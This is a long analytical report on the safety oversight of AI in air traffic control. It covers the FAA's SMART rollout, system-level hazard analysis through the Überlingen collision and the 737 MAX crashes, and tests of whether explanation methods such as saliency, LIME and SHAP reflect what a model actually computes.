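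The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026, with flights at the three main airports around Washington. Daleo reports in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the agency had planned to start in airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Broderick writes in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* that it had planned to expand "as the process is validated". On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 en route centres.

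### What the FAA has published about testing

More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to pause SMART a month earlier. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they had seen no reports on safety evaluation or testing. They asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA had validated their accuracy, and how the system performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether anyone had completed the safety assessment that the FAA's procedures call for. Several sources had told them that front-line staff learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all.

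In their letter, the lawmakers requested answers by 19 October. Pope reports that the FAA's November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The announcement came 50 days after the launch, although the lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation, which would have run until 20 December, would come before any national expansion.

In the results it has published, the FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, which saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. These figures measure efficiency. They do not show how many recommendations local managers rejected or whether the reroutes delayed other flights. Even if all 180 reroutes had gone smoothly, that would be weak evidence of safety, because it would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one reroute in 60 causes a problem.

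The FAA has published little about what SMART's users see. Its fact sheet says they will get a shared, real-time picture of schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions, and its June announcement adds that they will be able to overlay weather on flight paths. Neither mentions giving reasons for a recommendation or a level of confidence in it, both of which pilots' associations want an AI system to show along with its options. A weather map may let a manager judge whether a reroute is sensible, but it does not show how much weight SMART gave to the weather and how much to, say, staffing.

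Air Space Intelligence does have a record with airlines. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that Alaska Airlines has used the company's Flyways tool since 2021 to suggest routes to its dispatchers, who plan and follow its flights. Alaska credits Flyways with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. The dispatchers were sceptical at first, but a manager recalls that they accepted the tool fairly quickly once they saw the results.

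Good results are a reasonable basis for trusting a system in ordinary conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how it will perform in rare ones, so the pilots' associations want certification and understanding to come first. Alaska Airlines operates about 1,500 flights a day, while U.S. airspace handles more than 45,000. An airline's dispatchers can also take other airlines' traffic as given, but the FAA's planners have to manage all of it.

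Calling SMART an adviser could even reduce the testing it receives. According to the lawmakers, a White House memorandum classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, so an agency must test it before use, have the assessment independently reviewed and train operators. They asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in this class. The department says publicly that SMART does not actively manage aircraft. If it decided on that basis that SMART is not high-impact, the memorandum would not require it to take these steps.

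### The safety that limits could cost

Opponents of strict limits reply that people make fatal mistakes too, and that keeping AI out of decisions may lead to deaths. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that warnings had flashed on the controllers' screens at least 20 seconds before the crash, and asks whether AI working alongside them could have prevented it.

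An AI system with authority to act might have averted the danger, but one that noticed it two minutes earlier would only have had to warn the controller. Most of the safety that AI might add to air traffic control would come from warnings like this, which a limit on AI's authority allows. A ban on black-box AI might not allow them, which is another reason to treat the two restrictions separately.

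Even a warning tool may add less safety than its test results suggest. Suppose controllers working alone overlook ten conflicts in a million, and a tool catches eight of them, leaving two. If controllers come to rely on the tool and overlook 50 in a million, it catches 40 and leaves ten, the same number they overlooked without it.

The objection is stronger when there is no time for a person to act. A system that flew a TCAS manoeuvre itself would save most of the seconds that pilots take to respond. But engineers can automate such a manoeuvre with conventional logic, or use a conventional monitor to supervise a learned model. The limit reduces safety only if the learned model is clearly better than conventional software and no monitor can contain its mistakes. Somebody would have to demonstrate both, and most of the evidence they would need is missing, which is what justified the limit.

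AI systems can do much to prove their reliability without making real decisions, so limiting their authority now need not prevent them from being given more later. In a trial like the one Project Bluebird plans, researchers can compare an agent's choices with the controllers' for months before anyone acts on the agent's.

### When advice amounts to a decision

A more serious difficulty is that an adviser can steer decisions without formal authority. If an aid shows a captain only three of twelve possible airports, it has already excluded the other nine. This follows the pilots' rule about offering options, but the captain may never consider the best airport.

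SMART could have a similar influence on planners. Air Space Intelligence head Phillip Buckendorf says that people who spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from static displays now decide "against a predictive picture". AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* reports that Duffy has described a notice that would suggest a small change to a flight's path up to two hours before a conflict. As with the conflict probes at EASA's Level 1A, if the prediction misses a problem, no one receives a notice to reject.

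The three groups who handle a recommendation may also provide less protection than they seem to. If each group independently caught nine out of ten bad recommendations, only one in 1,000 would get through. But if all three rely on the same forecast, an error that the first group cannot see will probably escape the others too, and as many as one in ten could get through. Giving local managers an independent source of information, such as a weather forecast that SMART has not processed, might therefore stop more bad recommendations than adding a fourth group of reviewers.

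As a partial answer to this problem, the pilots' associations want the system to show how it selected its options, and they want a reliable record of what it showed the operator at any given time. Seeing how the options were selected would help a captain notice that the aid had left out airports without a hospital nearby. The record would help investigators work out why a sensible person made a bad choice. Both depend on the system reporting accurately what it did, so limiting its authority does not remove the need for validation or explanation.

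Regulators can also measure an advisory system's influence. The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations, whether they can override them, and whether the FAA logs what they do. A log would show how often managers agree with SMART, but not whether they would have made the same choice without it. On a sample of days, the FAA could ask managers to write down their own plan before seeing SMART's recommendation. If their plans matched SMART's 60% of the time, but they then accepted its recommendation 98% of the time, SMART would be changing their decision in at least 38% of cases. The FAA would then have good reason to test it as thoroughly as a system that decides for itself.

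## The case for explaining the whole system and not only its parts

Regulators usually apply proofs, demands for explanation and limits on authority to one AI system at a time. Specialists in system safety argue that this misses many accidents, because people and machines can cause an accident together even when each behaves as intended. In those cases, a sound explanation of each component doesn't explain why the accident happened.

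Neogi (2024), writing for NASA in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, states, "Safety is not an intrinsic property of an ML component." The same learned model may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. For example, a tool that suggests turns may stop working well once the neighbouring sector installs one too. Neogi adds that current methods cannot establish a whole system's properties from those of its components alone.

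In *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, Neogi (2025) lists three things that developers must check: that the component meets its specification, that the assumptions about its surroundings hold, and that the two together produce the required safety. A proof about a single network covers only the first.

### Safety as a problem of control

Traditional safety analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the results. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that this is no longer enough, because software rarely fails the way a valve does. When software contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended, but that behavior was unsafe in that system.

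The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator in Austria whose pedals kept breaking, although the real aircraft had the same pedals. The simulator's software did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, and without that cue the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The software needed fixing, but an engineer who looked only at the parts might have fitted stronger pedals or retrained the pilots instead.

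Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses actions using a *process model*, its picture of the current situation. Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong, even if nothing has broken.

In 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not register the landing, so the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, stayed shut. The software followed a sensible rule, because opening the reversers in flight is dangerous. But the pilots expected them to open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment. An explanation of the accident also has to include what the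 pilots believed and why nothing corrected that belief in time.

### Three tools and one sector

Suppose storms close the direct routes, and three airlines' routing tools each send 6 flights through the same sector further south, which has room for 10 more. The explanation on each screen is that the sector can take 10 more flights, so the plan leaves 4 places free. Each explanation is true, brief and relevant, but together the three plans send 18 flights to a sector with room for 10.

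Removing one tool would not solve the problem, because the other two would still send 12 flights to the sector. Each airline could truthfully say that the sector would have had too many flights even without its own. The developers could test each tool thousands of times against fixed traffic and never see an overload.

The sector is overloaded because all three tools counted the same 10 free places and none had information about the others' plans. Live data might not be enough to prevent this. If all three tools detect at the same moment that 18 flights are heading for the sector, each may withdraw its 6. The sector then has 10 free places again, and the tools send all 18 flights back.

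A shared register of reserved places would break the cycle. One tool would reserve 6 places and the next 4, leaving none for the last. The last airline's dispatcher would need an explanation that mentions the other airlines' reservations, because the sector might still look empty on the screen.

Leveson and Thomas use a similar example to explain why air traffic control exists. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many flights might try to land at Chicago at 5 pm. A central planner such as the FAA's SMART can coordinate its own recommendations, but it cannot by itself stop several airlines' tools from reacting to them the same way.

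### Two manoeuvres and one conflict

In other cases, removing any one of the actions would have prevented the problem. For example, aircraft A is cruising at 33,000 feet and aircraft B at 35,000 feet on a crossing route. One tool recommends that A climb to 34,000 feet to save fuel, and another recommends that B descend to 34,000 feet to avoid turbulence. Either change alone would keep the required 1,000 feet of vertical separation, but together they would put both aircraft at the same altitude.

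| A climbs | B descends | Vertical distance where the routes cross |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2,000 feet |
| Yes | No | 1,000 feet |
| No | Yes | 1,000 feet |
| Yes | Yes | None |

The conflict needed both A's climb and B's descent to happen. If an investigator asks what would have happened without each one separately, each looks like 100% of the cause, which gives a total of 200%.

Some attribution formulas would correct the total by giving each manoeuvre half the blame. But they would also divide the blame equally if A's climb had caused a conflict with a third aircraft, and B's descent a separate conflict with a fourth. In that case, the developers should correct both tools. When A and B conflict only with each other, each tool's advice is acceptable by itself, and the system needs a rule that only one aircraft at a time may have 34,000 feet at the crossing. The percentages are the same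 in both cases, so the developers can't use them to choose between these remedies.

### The collision over Überlingen

A conflict of this kind killed 71 people on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Their paths crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen, in airspace controlled from Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the events from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

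One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the controller's screen no longer showed conflict warnings, and the controller did not know this. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off for most of the last 12 minutes. A delayed Airbus was approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport, and the controller had to direct it from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency.

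The Tupolev and the Boeing were both at 36,000 feet. The controller had until 21:33:49 to send the Tupolev down at a normal rate of descent and keep the required separation. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict at 21:33:24 and tried 11 times to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both aircraft |
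| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, and the Boeing's captain complies |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, then wrongly tells the crew that the other aircraft is on their right |
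| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

BFU concluded that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, and that the controller's late instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

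Each participant had a reason for what they did. The controller saw two aircraft at the same level and told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed a controller who had clearly noticed the other aircraft, and the Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS. Both TCAS units worked as designed. But the controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory, but elsewhere described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions.

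The Tupolev's crew needed to keep in mind that when one crew gets a TCAS instruction to climb, the other gets one to descend. The BFU found that the crew did not consider this when making their decision. A better explanation of how TCAS had calculated its advice would probably not have helped them.

TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew did the opposite. But the version on board could do so only after the aircraft had crossed in height and moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, which did not happen because both were descending together. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In a simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the modified TCAS reversed its advice, which would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew had responded.

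### What changed afterwards

In October 2002, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. ICAO tightened its procedures in 2003. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the earlier rules differently because the rules were ambiguous. A later version, TCAS 7.1, improved the logic for reversing advice, and European rules required airliners to carry it by December 2015.

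The BFU also recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers on active duty at all times. According to FlightGlobal, the Swiss air traffic service Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

Controllers still usually learn of TCAS advisories by radio, although BFU recommended in 2004 that ICAO develop a way to send them to controllers automatically. At Überlingen, the crew reported the advisory by radio 23 seconds after it was issued, and nobody heard the report.

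TCAS and controllers had given conflicting instructions before. Albright's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in January 2001, after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. The pilots saw each other just in time.

The main remedy for pilots was a simple rule, which they can follow without an explanation. But to identify the right rule, investigators had to explain how the controller, the crews, TCAS and the manuals had interacted. This is a stronger argument for explaining whole systems to investigators and regulators than for giving pilots longer explanations in flight.

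### An assumption about pilots

The assumptions that developers need to check include how people will react. Neogi writes that if a component is safe only when people behave in a certain way, someone must find out whether they do. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when this check is inadequate.

A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

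Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted activation. Partly for that reason, it rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, rather than catastrophic. Regulators allow major failures to occur 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without reproducing the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that the sensor set off in the real flights.

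Neither the 737 MAX crashes nor the Überlingen collision involved machine learning. Engineers could read the rules of MCAS and TCAS, and could easily have explained why MCAS pushed the nose down. But they needed to explain how the safety case depended on pilots reacting as assumed, and what evidence supported that assumption.

The same weakness could affect AI systems, because developers often count on a person to correct them. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) note in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that current safety assurance relies on handing authority from an automated function back to a human. They warn that the human's picture of the aircraft's state may by then differ from the automation's.

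### Looking for unsafe interactions in advance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method based on STAMP for finding such problems before an accident. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They look for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally work out why a person or program might take them.

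An AI adviser might suggest clearances to an en route controller. The loss to prevent is a collision, and the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum. In the control structure, the adviser influences the controller, who instructs the crew, who fly the aircraft. Radar and radio provide feedback. TCAS can also instruct the crew, and the next sector has its own controller and adviser.

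Analysts then ask whether it could be dangerous to give each suggestion or instruction, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon. The table shows some examples of these dangers, in which every part may be working as designed.

| Unsafe interaction | Why it could happen | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser suggests a climb while TCAS is telling the crew to descend | The adviser receives no data on TCAS advisories | The controller needs to know that TCAS is active and that the suggestion no longer applies |
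| Two advisers send aircraft to the same level at a sector boundary | Each has only its own sector's plan | Both controllers need to see who has reserved the level |
| The adviser gives no warning of a conflict | It assumes that a crew is following an instruction they misheard | The controller needs to see what the adviser expects the aircraft to do, and where radar disagrees |
| The controller issues a good suggestion too late | Another radio call came first | The controller needs to know when the suggestion expires |
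| The controller issues a turn but not the turn back | The adviser treats both turns as one plan | The controller needs to know that the first turn is safe only if the second follows |

Two aircraft closing at 900 knots cover five nautical miles, the entire separation minimum, in 20 seconds. If an adviser's recommendation to turn arrives 20 seconds late, a perfect explanation of why the turn was right may therefore persuade a controller to do something dangerous. Telling the controller when the advice expires would be more useful.

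None of the explanations in the table describes how the model weighed its inputs. Most state an assumption or a limit, and good design could make some of the explanations unnecessary. For example, the adviser could remove an expired suggestion from the screen.

Explaining the whole system does not replace work on individual models, because the analysis still requires some understanding of the model itself. To work out why the adviser might miss a conflict, analysts must know what information it uses and which situations it handles badly. This is harder to establish for a neural network than for conventional software.

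### Explaining several learning agents at once

The problem is harder if several agents learn together, because each adapts to the others' behavior. Suppose one company's drones learn to turn right when they meet head-on, while another company's learn to turn left. Each fleet is safe by itself, but when drones from the two fleets meet head-on, both move to the same side. "It turned to avoid the other drone" is a correct explanation of each turn, but it omits the convention that made the turn safe in training.

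Sharifi and colleagues' simulations of two drone fleets over Dallas show how researchers can test such mixtures, but explaining the results is a separate task. If ten aircraft can each speed up, slow down or hold their speed, they have 3^10 (59,049) possible joint decisions at every step. An investigator who changes one aircraft's decision at a time examines only 20 alternatives, and might find that none of them prevents a conflict. Changing two decisions at a time adds 180, and changing three adds another 960. A computer could easily simulate all of these for one moment, but the number grows rapidly when a conflict develops over several minutes.

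In one attempt to make such behaviour easier to understand, *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2022) estimated how much each agent contributed to its team's success in simple simulated games. Accident investigators need explanations of single episodes, but the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot provide these and gives only a general account of the agents.

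*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) comes closer to explaining coordination. It describes a program that summarises which agents work together on which tasks, and in what order, and answers questions about the agents' behaviour. In a user study, these explanations improved people's performance. But the agents carried out tasks such as search and rescue in simple simulated worlds, where an error is much less serious than a loss of separation.

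*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo and Wei, 2022) used decision trees to explain a learned separation model's choices in simulated traffic. Such a tree can relate one aircraft's instruction to the traffic around it, but it does not by itself show that two instructions are dangerous only in combination, as with A's climb and B's descent.

None of the three studies tested its explanations with controllers handling live traffic. They show that programs can describe some group behaviour, but they do not yet show that anyone could use the descriptions to approve a separation system or investigate an accident.

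### Can a regulator certify a whole system?

Critics object that a whole system is too broad to certify. The maker of a tool that suggests clearances does not control TCAS, the crews' training or the tool used in the next sector. If 20 systems affect one another, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider, and updating any one system could mean reopening the analysis.

It is also not obvious where the system to be explained ends. *Final Report*, a re-analysis of the BFU's Überlingen investigation, went beyond the original scope and examined what had shaped the controller's dealings with the crews and with neighbouring centres. Experts drew the boundary differently even after the accident, so an applicant can hardly be sure of drawing it correctly before one.

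STPA also has no threshold for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Leveson defines risk by how well a system's controls keep it within safe limits, not by the probability of failure. A regulator who must decide whether a function fails less than once in a billion hours cannot do so from a list of unsafe interactions.

Supporters can reply that the analysis can start from a short list of hazards instead of every possible group of components. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten and working downwards. This can produce requirements for particular components, which a regulator can check in the usual way. For example, "the adviser must withdraw its suggestion within one second of receiving a TCAS advisory" is specific enough to certify, unlike "the system must be safe". That requirement would also show that somebody has to supply the advisory data.

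Good design can reduce the number of interactions that matter. Neogi recommends making individual components guarantee a safety property even if the rest of the system fails. In the routing example, a register that rejects the eleventh reservation would prevent the overload regardless of how the three tools make decisions, provided no airline can bypass it. As with a runtime monitor, engineers could check this simple program without understanding the tools.

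Developers can test assumptions about people too. Suppose a safety case assumes that controllers reject at least nine in ten dangerous suggestions. If controllers in a simulator reject 29 out of 29, that supports the assumption with 95% confidence, as long as the trials are independent and representative. The result may still be too optimistic, because people who know they are being tested are likely to be more alert than they would be after months of good advice.

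The reply is weaker on whether STPA finds enough of the dangerous interactions. Leveson and Thomas write in their 2018 handbook that in many evaluations STPA found everything older methods found, and more. But both helped develop the method, and Leveson acknowledges in 2026 that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, the most common method in the process industries. Many of the published comparisons used simple examples or inexperienced STPA teams.

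Leveson considers a study of a fertiliser plant the best comparison so far. A team of experts used HAZOP, which looks for deviations from normal operation, and produced 436 actions to make the plant safer. They still missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team applied STPA to the same design without knowing about the fire, which made the test fairer than most. However, a study of one chemical plant is weak evidence of how many interactions STPA would miss in a busy sector with several learned models.

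A regulator could therefore require the analysis without treating a finished list as proof of safety. It would also have to decide who is responsible for the combination, since no airline in the routing example would naturally apply for approval of all three tools together. The air traffic service is the obvious candidate because it already manages the sector, but it would need to be told about changes. Zurich's air traffic service had a risk manager who could have assessed the maintenance work before the Überlingen collision, but the risk manager did not know it was planned.

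## Whether computed explanations match what the model did

Analysts looking for dangerous interactions need to know what information a model relies on. With a neural network, they usually have to get this from a separate explanation program, which may identify the wrong cause. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that explanations produced after the fact can create "a false sense of understanding" and need rigorous validation.

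### A decision simple enough to check by hand

*Gradient saliency*, one of the simplest methods, measures how much a model's output would change if one input changed very slightly. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the output is often the value *Q* of its best action, which is the total reward the agent predicts if it takes that action now. The saliency of input *sᵢ* is then the size of the slope:

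saliency of *sᵢ* = | ∂ max *Q* / ∂*sᵢ* |

Take an agent that must turn an aircraft left or right and has learned these values from two inputs, *x* and *y*:

*Q*(left) = 10 + 5*x* + *y*

*Q*(right) = 9 + 5*x* − *y*

When *x* and *y* are both zero, left scores 10 and right scores 9, so the agent turns left. The slope of the larger value is 5 for *x* and 1 for *y*, and a chart of these results would give *x* 83% of the importance. But *x* adds the same amount to both scores, so no change in *x* can ever alter the turn. The choice depends on the difference between the scores:

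*Q*(left) − *Q*(right) = 1 + 2*y*

The agent turns left whenever *y* is above −0.5, regardless of *x*. In a real system, *x* might be a tailwind that shortens the flight whichever way the aircraft turns, and *y* might be the side on which another aircraft will pass.

The saliency calculation is correct, but it shows what affects the reward the agent predicts. A controller who asks "why left?" wants to know what affects the choice. To show that, developers should calculate the slope of the difference in predicted reward, which is 0 for *x* and 2 for *y*.

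### What other methods calculate

Saliency covers only tiny changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) covers a wider neighbourhood. The program generates many variations *z* of a situation, runs the model *f* on each, and looks for a simple formula *g*, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

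The factor *π* gives more weight to variations close to the original situation, and *Ω* penalizes complicated formulas. The weights in *g* serve as the explanation, and they depend on how far the variations range. When LIME is used to explain the agent's turn, it identifies *y* as important if *y* varies between −1 and 1, but if *y* varies only between −0.4 and 0.4, the agent turns left every time, so LIME identifies nothing as important.

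SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the inputs. It uses a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *S* runs over every group of inputs that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have baseline values, such as averages. The formula is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output when *i* is added. The same formula assigns half the blame for their conflict to aircraft A's climb and half to aircraft B's descent, because each has no effect when added first and the whole effect when added second.

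The sum has 32 terms with six inputs and nearly 10^60 with 200, so programs estimate it from a sample of the terms. The result also depends on the baseline. A crosswind of 10 knots counts against Pittsburgh if the baseline is 5 knots, and in its favour if the baseline is 15.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) suggests using LIME and SHAP to show controllers how speed, altitude and position affect a recommendation. Researchers have used SHAP to check whether a model that predicts air traffic incidents relies on sensible factors, such as controller workload and visibility. In aerodynamics, Vinuesa and colleagues report that engineers used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then reduced drag by rewarding a learning control system for acting on them. This is some evidence that SHAP identified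 the right structures, because the wrong ones would probably have helped less.

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change in the situation *s* that would have altered the decision:

minimise distance(*s*, *s′*), where the best action in *s′* differs from the best action in *s*

In the worked example, the explanation would be that the agent turns right if *y* falls below −0.5. For a diversion aid, it might be that Buffalo would have ranked first if the crosswind at Pittsburgh had been eight knots stronger. Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement by rerunning the model with the changed input. For small networks, solvers like those that researchers used on ACAS Xu could also prove that no smaller change would have the same effect. Developers still have to exclude changes that cannot happen and decide whether one knot of wind is a smaller change than one mile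 of visibility.

*Reward decomposition* applies only to reinforcement learning. Developers split the reward into parts, such as separation and delay, and train the agent to predict each part separately:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(separation) + *Q*(delay) + …

If a left turn scores −2 for separation and −5 for delay, while flying straight on scores −30 and −1, the turn wins by 24 points, gaining 28 on separation and losing 4 on delay. The agent chooses by adding up these numbers, so the breakdown is part of the decision and not a later approximation of it. But the breakdown doesn't show which aircraft led the agent to predict −30, or whether that prediction was right.

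Engineers can also record a network's choices in many situations and fit a decision tree to them, as Guo and Wei did for aircraft separation. They can measure the tree's fidelity:

fidelity = situations in which tree and network choose the same action / all situations tested

*xSRL* (2024) applies the same measure to the graphs it uses to explain learning agents. A high score may mean little, however. For example, if a network keeps the aircraft's heading in 95% of situations, a tree with the single rule "never turn" has a fidelity of 95% but gets every turn wrong. Developers should therefore also report fidelity separately for the situations in which the network acts.

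### An agent that steers round a no-fly zone

Mehmeti and colleagues tried gradient saliency on a simplified air traffic problem. An aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, from the top centre to a target at the bottom centre. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of five miles lies in the middle. At each step, the agent can turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or keep its heading. A neural network with two layers of 128 units scores these three actions from six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. In training, the agent lost 200 points for entering the zone, 50 for touching the edge of the square and two for each move away from the target. It gained up to 200 for reaching the target.

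The researchers charted the saliency of each input during a sample flight of about 315 steps, in which the aircraft curved round the zone and reached its target. For roughly the first 140 steps, the zone and the target both mattered. The saliency of the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close by, and the target mattered most after that. The researchers concluded that the agent balances safety against progress and changes its priorities as the danger recedes.

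The charts do not establish this. The paper puts the zone's centre at (20, 20) and describes only the starting heading as random. If the zone never moved in training, its coordinates were always 20, and the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to other values.

One trained network might calculate a value *V* from the aircraft's position and heading, while a second calculates *V* + 7(*c* − 20), where *c* is a coordinate of the zone. If *c* is 20 in every training flight, the two networks give identical values and would fly those flights in the same way. Yet the saliency of *c* is 0 in the first network and 7 in the second. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so the saliency of *c* may depend largely on the random weights with which training began.

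The zone's saliency peaked close to the zone, even though an agent can avoid a fixed zone just by learning which positions are bad. One possible reason is that the 200-point penalty makes the network's values change steeply there, which could make the output more sensitive to several inputs at once, including some that carry no information.

The distance to the target is also hard to interpret because the aircraft's position determines it. The slope describes the effect of changing the distance while the position stays the same, which can't happen. The network can get the same information from the distance or the coordinates, so how much importance each receives is partly arbitrary. The researchers also used the slope of the largest predicted reward. Late in the flight, distance may rank high because it affects the predicted reward of all three actions, like *x* in the worked example, even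 if it hardly affects which action the network chooses.

Some simple experiments would settle most of the question of whether the explanations match what the agent did. Developers could move the zone five miles to one side in the simulator and see whether the aircraft changes its route. They could retrain the agent without the zone's coordinates to see whether it needs them to fly as well. They could also train 20 agents from different random starting weights. If the agents flew alike but their charts differed, the charts would reflect chance differences in training.

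Mehmeti and colleagues present saliency as a preliminary approach and plan to add counterfactuals. They also list reward decomposition among their analyses, but the paper gives no breakdown of the agent's scores. They describe the peak near the zone as "heightened awareness", the kind of human metaphor that Vinuesa and colleagues say can obscure what a model computes.

### Tests that compare an explanation with the model

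In a *model randomisation* test, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that two methods for explaining image networks, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the test when Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Some methods highlight the edges in an image whatever the network has learned, and people find the result convincing because the edges outline the object.

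*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can pass the test and still be uninformative. The charts for the no-fly zone would almost certainly pass even if the agent had learned nothing from the zone's coordinates, because new random weights would change the saliency of those coordinates.

The result also depends on how researchers compare two explanations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that some explanation maps kept a structural similarity to the originals of about 0.45 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids this measure because part of the similarity comes from the image itself and survives randomisation. A score in that range could therefore reflect a fault in the explanation or in the measure.

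In *deletion tests*, researchers leave the model unchanged and remove inputs in order of their supposed importance to see whether the output changes faster than when they remove inputs at random. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, reports that Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features, retrained the models, and found that several explanation methods did little better than random rankings. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version for learning agents, in which researchers remove the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical and check that performance falls, then remove the others and check that it does not.

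Deletion tests can mislead in the same way as saliency. In the worked example, when *x* is 2 and *y* is −1, left scores 19 and right scores 20, so the agent turns right.

| Change | Best score | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Right |
| Set *x* to zero | 10 | Right |
| Set *y* to zero | 20 | Left |

Researchers who measured the score would conclude that only *x* matters, and researchers who measured the turn would conclude that only *y* does.

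A tester cannot simply remove an input from a network and must put another value in its place. If the tester replaces an aircraft's altitude with zero, the network receives data describing an airliner cruising at sea level. A large change in its output may show only that the network was not trained on such a case. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that results vary with what replaces the deleted part, how much the tester removes at a time and which output the tester measures.

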